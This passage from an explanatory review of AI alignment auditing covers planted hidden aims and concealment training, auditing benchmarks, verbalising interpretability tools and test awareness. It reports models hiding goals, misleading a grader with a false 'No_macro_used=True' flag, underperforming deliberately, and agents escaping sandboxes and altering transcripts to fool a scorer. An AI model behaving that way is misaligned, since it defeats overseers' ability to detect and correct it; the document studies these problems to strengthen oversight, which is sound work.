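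Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected patterns in the models were true of patients. Of 601 relationships the auditor found in the eight models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Because the auditor's descriptions matched the models' predictions closely, much of what it described was probably noise that the models had learned.

### From tested flaws to the next model

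By the calculation used earlier for clean test results, the program that found all 24 stroke-model flaws could still miss up to 12% of flaws generated in the same way. The experiment sets no limit on the miss rate for other kinds of flaws. The strength of the flaw also matters. Adebayo and colleagues tested only models that followed the mark more than 85% of the time, and the one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was weak.

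A detector that works well on one type of model may not work on another. Reese and colleagues report that detectors developed for images often failed on language, and that adapting them took significant work. Searching a model's weights for statistical anomalies was fast and worked best on small models with known examples for comparison, but it became much less effective on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger remained more effective as models grew, but needed much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, whose hidden behaviours can depend on an abstract idea or on the course of a conversation.

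Liu and Yang's results could therefore support a certificate about the auditor, namely that GPT-6 Astra, given this prompt, finds most large flaws of three named kinds in stroke models trained on one trial. The certificate would not cover the next clinical model the auditor examines, even if the audit found nothing. An evaluator could get more relevant evidence about that model by planting flaws of the suspected kind, at several strengths, in copies of it and repeating the audit. The resulting miss rate would still apply only to the kinds of flaw the evaluator planted.

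## Language models with planted behaviours

The flaw in a language model may be an aim or a habit, which the auditor has to identify from an enormous range of possibilities and describe in words. Researchers call a language model with such a planted flaw a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in place of people.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained it to do whatever it believed reward models like, even when it knew users would not like it. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.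 They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of these biases. The model went on to exploit the other five too, which suggests it had learned a general aim. The training also taught it to hide this aim.

Four teams tried to discover the aim. Two could use SAEs and quickly found it through features related to the biases of reward models. The third had no SAEs, but it had the training data and could write the beginning of the model's answer. It began the answer with what looked like a private note about what not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the aim. The fourth team could use only the ordinary interface and failed to find the aim.

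The game is good evidence that SAE features can lead people to a hidden aim in a large language model. It is weaker evidence of how much the SAEs helped, because the third team succeeded without them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, so the SAE teams had other help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the data, which in this case stated key facts about the aim. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the game did not measure how often such audits raise false alarms.

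AI agents can play a game repeatedly, unlike people, who can't replay it once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gave the same model to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent found the planted aim in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

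### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One model is too few to compare auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a particular context.

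Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. At first, the models trained on demonstrations admitted to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%.

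A second round of training therefore taught the models not to confess to their planted behaviours. The milder version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gave them evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter version, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also gave them confessions to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the audited model and set its instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviours. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each audited model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

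Five of the tools were white-box. One showed the agent SAE features, another showed logit lens readings, and a third showed answers from an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it wrote. One direction was meant to make the model more honest, and the other came from prompts that had drawn out confessions.

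The black-box tools relied on a chat model's ability to continue any text. With prefilling, the agent wrote the start of the model's answer. With user sampling, it had the model write the user's next message, and with text completion, it removed the chat format. A fourth tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program. Three others were "scaffolded" versions of the first three, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

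The basic agent, with no extra tool, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling 51.6%. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques were no better than chatting. The results for white-box tools depended on how the models were trained.

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Average change from the five white-box tools | Success with scaffolded text completion |
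|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | SFT | less than 1 point (about 34% either way) | about 31%, averaged over both groups |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points | |

The 31% can be calculated from the other figures, since the four groups are equal in size and average 58.0%. The best tool's lead therefore comes from the models trained on documents. This makes sense, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when it continues raw text.

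Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools made almost no difference, but results varied somewhat by tool. Honesty steering lowered performance on every group. On the first group it scored 11 points below the basic agent, which means the other four white-box tools averaged about 51% there. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

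The gain in the first group may also reflect tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training, and six of those 12 belong to the first group. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the other six belong to the third group, where the tools did not help.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, for three reasons.

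Agents underused the tools or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's answer, they often started it with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

Some tools also distracted agents from better evidence. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then pursued. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the basic agent, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

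The third reason is that relevant evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gives the expected test results. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which hinted that the behaviour involved such problems. The agent saw this feature and asked generic questions about puzzles and code, but didn't test whether the model cheated.

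SAEs helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The basic agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs, and in 8 when it also had SAE features about AI governance. Activation oracles raised this to 14 and two of the black-box tools to 15, and this behaviour was one of those used to tune the tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote user messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

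These results come from audits in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and much stronger models are now available. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best current agent could do with an SAE, but they show that an audit can miss the answer even when a tool's output contains it.

### How the way of planting changes the audit

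The four groups could differ simply because one kind of training makes a behaviour stronger, and so easier to find by any method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

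The results still varied greatly with the training method, and the same method could make one quirk easy to find and another hard. However, when Szablewski and colleagues repeated part of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data, instead of adding the quirk afterwards, the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. This method is also closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise.

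Quirks were harder still to identify in "students", models that learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. This may be because the texts used to plant a quirk directly have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, while students learn from ordinary-looking answers and don't pick up those traces. Diluting the training data with unrelated text was meant to have a similar effect, but in eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

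In most of these tests, the tools compared each model with the original version from before the quirk was planted. A real audit may not have access to that version, and the tools generally did worse when they had only the finished model.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) raises the concern that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. One of the damaged cake-baking models from the earlier study repeated itself when asked ordinary questions, although it showed its quirk as often as an undamaged one. Across 19 of those models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. So unrealistic models don't always make interpretability methods look better than they are.

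Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. Depending on the version, the model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 versions, produced by different training methods, and a judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21.

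The damage done by training was again related to how much the tools revealed, but the direction depended on the bias. The tools revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. Black-box audits were more successful on models that mentioned the bias more often when explaining their answers, with a correlation of 0.79.

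These are all correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that preserving a model's abilities causes an audit to succeed or fail. In practice, an audit's sensitivity measured on one kind of planted model may not apply to another, even if the behaviour is the same and equally strong. Its sensitivity to a behaviour that nobody planted is even less clear.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on naturally occurring behaviours. These behaviours have no known cause to check an explanation against, so the researchers asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, which they could measure.

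The CHIVE pipeline looks for odd answers in a large collection of mostly real user conversations. In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent then tried various edits to find the cause. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were probably responsible.

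Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a claim that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

A predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows results for this predictor and two others on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

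| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them considerably worse. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could consult the tools more often. Karvonen and colleagues also had another AI model spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

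The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, the predictor changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards saying that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the feature caused the behaviour. In a sample of 479 true claims, the description stated the causal link for only three. Less explicit hints were more common, but the predictor could usually get the same information by reading the conversation.

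### Reading without intervening

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's activations, but not change them or edit the prompt. The right answer to each claim is determined by editing the prompt, so a predictor that could do this could find the answer by running the experiment. Changing the activations could come close to running that experiment. The restriction excludes steering and patching, so the negative result does not apply to those methods.

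The task also differs from an audit. The predictor already knows the behaviour and has a proposed cause to assess, while an auditor often has neither. The causes are also visible in the prompt, whereas a planted behaviour often leaves something in the activations that has no source there. For example, researchers have trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it. An auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active at the start of the answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. An unplanted flaw might leave a similar trace, and this experiment would not have tested whether the tools can find it.

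Karvonen and colleagues accept that the task has no direct use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They defend it as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool can't identify causes when the answer is known, it deserves less trust when the answer is unknown. This argument is reasonable for claims about why a model gave a particular answer, but weaker when the tool only has to suggest what to investigate.

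Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of that use too. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to suggest the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLAs had suggested. But the models were told which behaviour to explain, and an auditor may not know that there is a strange behaviour to look for.

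### What a clean audit is worth

The AuditBench results can be used to estimate how much a clean audit should reassure someone. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a flaw before the audit, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate. The probability of a flaw after a clean result is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that one model in ten has a flaw like those in AuditBench, and that audits raise a false alarm on 10% of sound models. With scaffolded text completion, $s$ is 0.58 and the probability after a clean audit is

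$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.042}{0.852} \approx 4.9\%.$$

With the basic agent, the sensitivity is 35.5%, and the probability after a clean audit falls only to 7.4%. The white-box tools contribute even less. On the models where they helped, they raised the sensitivity from 40.2% to 46.9%, which lowers the probability from 6.9% to 6.2%.

The 10% false alarm rate is an assumption, because it can't be measured on AuditBench, where all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent must also name ten candidates every time, so the benchmark has no rule for declaring a model sound. If an evaluator treated any candidate as an alarm, every sound model would fail. The calculation therefore assumes that someone checks the candidates, confirms every correct one, and wrongly confirms a flaw in 10% of sound models.

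The next table shows how much the answer depends on the false alarm rate and the kind of model. In every row, the probability before the audit is 10%.

| Audit | Sensitivity | After a clean result, false alarm rate 10% | After a clean result, false alarm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, all models | 35.5% | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion, all models | 58.0% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
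| The same tool, models trained on documents | 84.6% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| The same tool, models trained on demonstrations | 31.4% | 7.8% | 13.2% |

When the false alarm rate is higher than the sensitivity, a clean result raises the probability of a flaw, because the audit flags sound models more often than flawed ones. The last two rows also differ widely, so an evaluator who doesn't know which kind of planted model the real one resembles can't tell whether a clean audit has cut the probability of a flaw by four-fifths or by about a fifth.

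Two other audits did include sound models, but very few. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Anthropic's behavioural audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary of about 2,100 transcripts lost the incriminating ones among many minor faults. An audit that raises no false alarms on two sound models could still have a false alarm rate of up to 78%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three for larger samples. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide.

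*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a worse result for models that deliberately underperform. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly, and harmless quirks triggered false alarms.

### Repeating a clean audit

Repeating an audit with the same agent and tools does less to make up for low sensitivity than independent runs would, because the repeated runs tend to miss the same flaws. Three independent runs, each with a 58% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it only 7% of the time.

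In AuditBench, for example, the basic agent identified strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and deference to users even when they are wrong in 17 of 64. Each behaviour was tested on four models, with 16 runs per model. If a model has one of these two behaviours, with equal probability, a single run has a 39.8% chance of missing it. The table shows the chance that every run misses it, calculated both by treating the runs as independent with this average miss rate and by using each behaviour's own miss rate.

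| Number of runs | All miss, if runs were independent | All miss, with the separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.3% |

After five clean runs, raising the average miss rate to the fifth power underestimates the chance of a miss by a factor of ten. The first clean run suggests that the behaviour is the hard one to find, so the next run is less likely to find it than the average implies. If the audit never finds some behaviours, repeating it can't reduce the chance of missing them.

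Using a different method helps more than repeating the same one if the two methods miss different things. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, although its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Different tools can still miss the same behaviours, especially when the same agent interprets their output. On the models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter concealment training, none of the 12 tools raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

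## Interpretability findings from released models

When a developer audits a model before release, nobody has planted a flaw, so there is no known answer to compare the findings with. The published results are like medical case reports in that each describes one case, proposes a cause and lists the tests that support it. A report can be convincing about its own case, but it doesn't show how often the same auditors were wrong in other cases.

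The most complete set of cases comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. How much to trust these cases depends partly on how an NLA learns to write its descriptions.

### How an NLA learns

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The first half receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted into the prompt where a word would normally go. It then generates a few short paragraphs. The second half rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs.

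Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave them examples to imitate. They cut passages of text off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model might be "thinking about" there. They measured success as the share of variance recovered,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

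where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After imitating the examples, an NLA typically scores 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which increases the probability of descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA's reconstruction score does not depend on whether its descriptions are true. If the first half wrote "winter" for every activation about contracts, and the second half learned to turn "winter" back into an activation about contracts, the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false. A deliberate test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something close to this. An NLA that started from entirely implausible examples reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary NLAs, although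 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend on exact wording. But the "winter" code would probably survive translation too, so this test can't rule out a consistent false meaning.

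The researchers also checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about passages against the passages themselves. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes.

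All of these error checks compare claims about the input with the input itself, which anyone can look up. The researchers had no such reference for claims about the model's reasoning, so they needed other methods to support each case.

### Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, the user had mentioned vodka. However, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

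The researchers suspected that faulty training examples had taught the model to guess a user's native language. They searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. These examples strongly support the hypothesis because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

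In a second case, a user told the model to compute a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

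They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature influences a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 492 did. This is good evidence that an answer computed earlier had more influence than the tool's result, but much weaker evidence about deception, because the graph didn't test for a plan to deceive and the NLA could have left one out of its text.

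For two further cases, the researchers intervened by editing the NLA's text. Opus 4.6 follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit", and the descriptions mention a rabbit before the model starts the second line. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the second half of the NLA to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme.

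In the other intervention, the prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference at a single token. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The edit didn't include any particular answer, so it can't have worked just by making one word more likely. However, the even answers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce them through Anthropic's public interface.

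### Signs that the model suspected a test

Tests of a model's behavior are informative only if the model acts as it would in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one conversation, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

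To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation. A grading model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a conversation counted as showing test awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

The awareness rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 conversations in which Anthropic staff used the coding tool Claude Code. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

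The 4% baseline is rough because it comes from only 50 conversations. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate of 6% isn't clearly different from ordinary use. Grading errors also add up, because a conversation counts if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 100, it would flag about 40% of conversations with no sign of awareness. The low rate on the coding conversations is therefore more reassuring than the 97% agreement, at least for conversations of that kind.

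The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA showed suspicion. Sampling explains part of this gap. If the suspicion affected 20 tokens in a response of 5,000, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness. This is one of the few cases where the right answer is known, because the model had written it down.

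The researchers then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. They also took the direction that separates a prompt announcing a test from a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding this direction to the model's activations increased measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced measured awareness.

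The steering result is only partly independent evidence, because the NLA was reading activations that the researchers had just altered. It shows that the NLA can detect the steering direction. The realistic prompts are better evidence that the measure tracks something in the model's normal processing, though they also changed the text that the NLA's descriptions reflect. The paper concludes that NLAs can identify unspoken test awareness, but it recommends using the measure only to compare tests, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

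Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI and judgement, describes mixed evidence on whether models behave better when they suspect a test, as researchers often assume. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it acted less ethically when it treated the scenario as a puzzle. Signs of test awareness are therefore a reason to distrust a test result, but they don't show whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

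### NLAs in an auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known, deliberately planted aim, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the 2025 auditing game. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The NLA wasn't trained on the invented documents that had planted the aim, but it started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained some of the documents' effects.

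| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the aim, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Early training text only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because searching the text was enough | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

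The first row is the most relevant to outside auditors, who rarely have a developer's training data. But the choice of layer mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the wider idea of reward models. The researchers used an earlier layer because previous work had located the idea there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such guide. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. That is fair, since such evidence can be sound, but it helps the agents that have internal tools. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases the agents found. As before, the game doesn't measure a false alarm rate.

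### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards have included evidence from inside the model since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic studied whether that model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Nanda (2025), who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective in this work than complex methods. Anthropic's later research on the same model found internal representations of emotion concepts that causally influence its outputs, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the company's research feed.

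For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors combined steering with NLAs, steering the model away from test awareness in nine alignment tests. In six, the model had shown almost no awareness, spoken or unspoken, even without steering. In the other three, spoken and unspoken awareness both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

The card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a more troubling case from training. The task forbade macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output included no such reasoning. The script shows the macro and the false line, while the explanation of their purpose comes from the NLA and is less certain. The steering experiment on odd and even numbers shows that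 an unspoken reward can influence Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting, but it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in this script.

The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The result concerns performance rather than a particular internal state, but it affects how much an auditor can learn from the model's written reasoning.

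Interpretability tools keep changing, and a system card that uses a new tool can't rely on error rates measured for the old one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The original averages the effect of activations over many positions in a text, and some very noisy positions distort the average. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as preliminary.

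### What one case establishes

The rigged calculator case is good evidence that, in one conversation with one version of Opus 4.6, an answer the model had computed earlier was present in its activations and influenced the output more than the tool did. The poem and reward formula cases support similarly narrow claims with a direct intervention. None of these results shows how often the model ignores a tool for this reason, or what else was wrong with the model.

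The sensitivity of such an audit is unknown for several reasons. Audits usually start from a behaviour someone has already noticed. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, and conversations in real audits are often longer. They also suspect that a model may hold some information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so an NLA's output might never include it.

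Developers also choose which cases to publish. Suppose a tool suggests a cause for 100 odd behaviours and is right about 30. If a company writes up ten of the confirmed cases, readers see a tool that was right ten times out of ten. This can happen without intent to mislead, because an explanation that failed when checked makes a poor case study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do report several failures, including the awareness their method missed. To estimate how often a tool is right, readers would need a list of every behaviour it was used on.

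### Internal evidence after incidents

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, which they expected a scorer to read. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

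Internal evidence could have helped here, since an agent's edits to its transcript don't change a separate record of its activations. Yet Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR couldn't even query the main model involved. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internals, but the public explanation of the incident doesn't rest on such evidence.

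Detecting the incident may not have required internal evidence. OpenAI concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The stronger argument for internal evidence is that the transcripts can't settle why the agents acted as they did if the agents may have edited them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in investigating recent incidents, because explaining them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" or which part of its situation drove its decision. Some of these questions can also be answered without access to the model's activations. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When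 the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. This is strong evidence that ignorance of the target's identity was not the main cause.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the evaluations before deployment had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. It now monitors its agents continuously. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on activations as the first layer of this system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such tests can measure how many known problems a monitor catches, which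 case reports can't.

### What the laboratories want from interpretability

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction. For years, the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It will look for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and do basic research on how models think and generalise.

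Written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Lindsey cites the result on Mythos 5.2 and a report by OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this trend to continue. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

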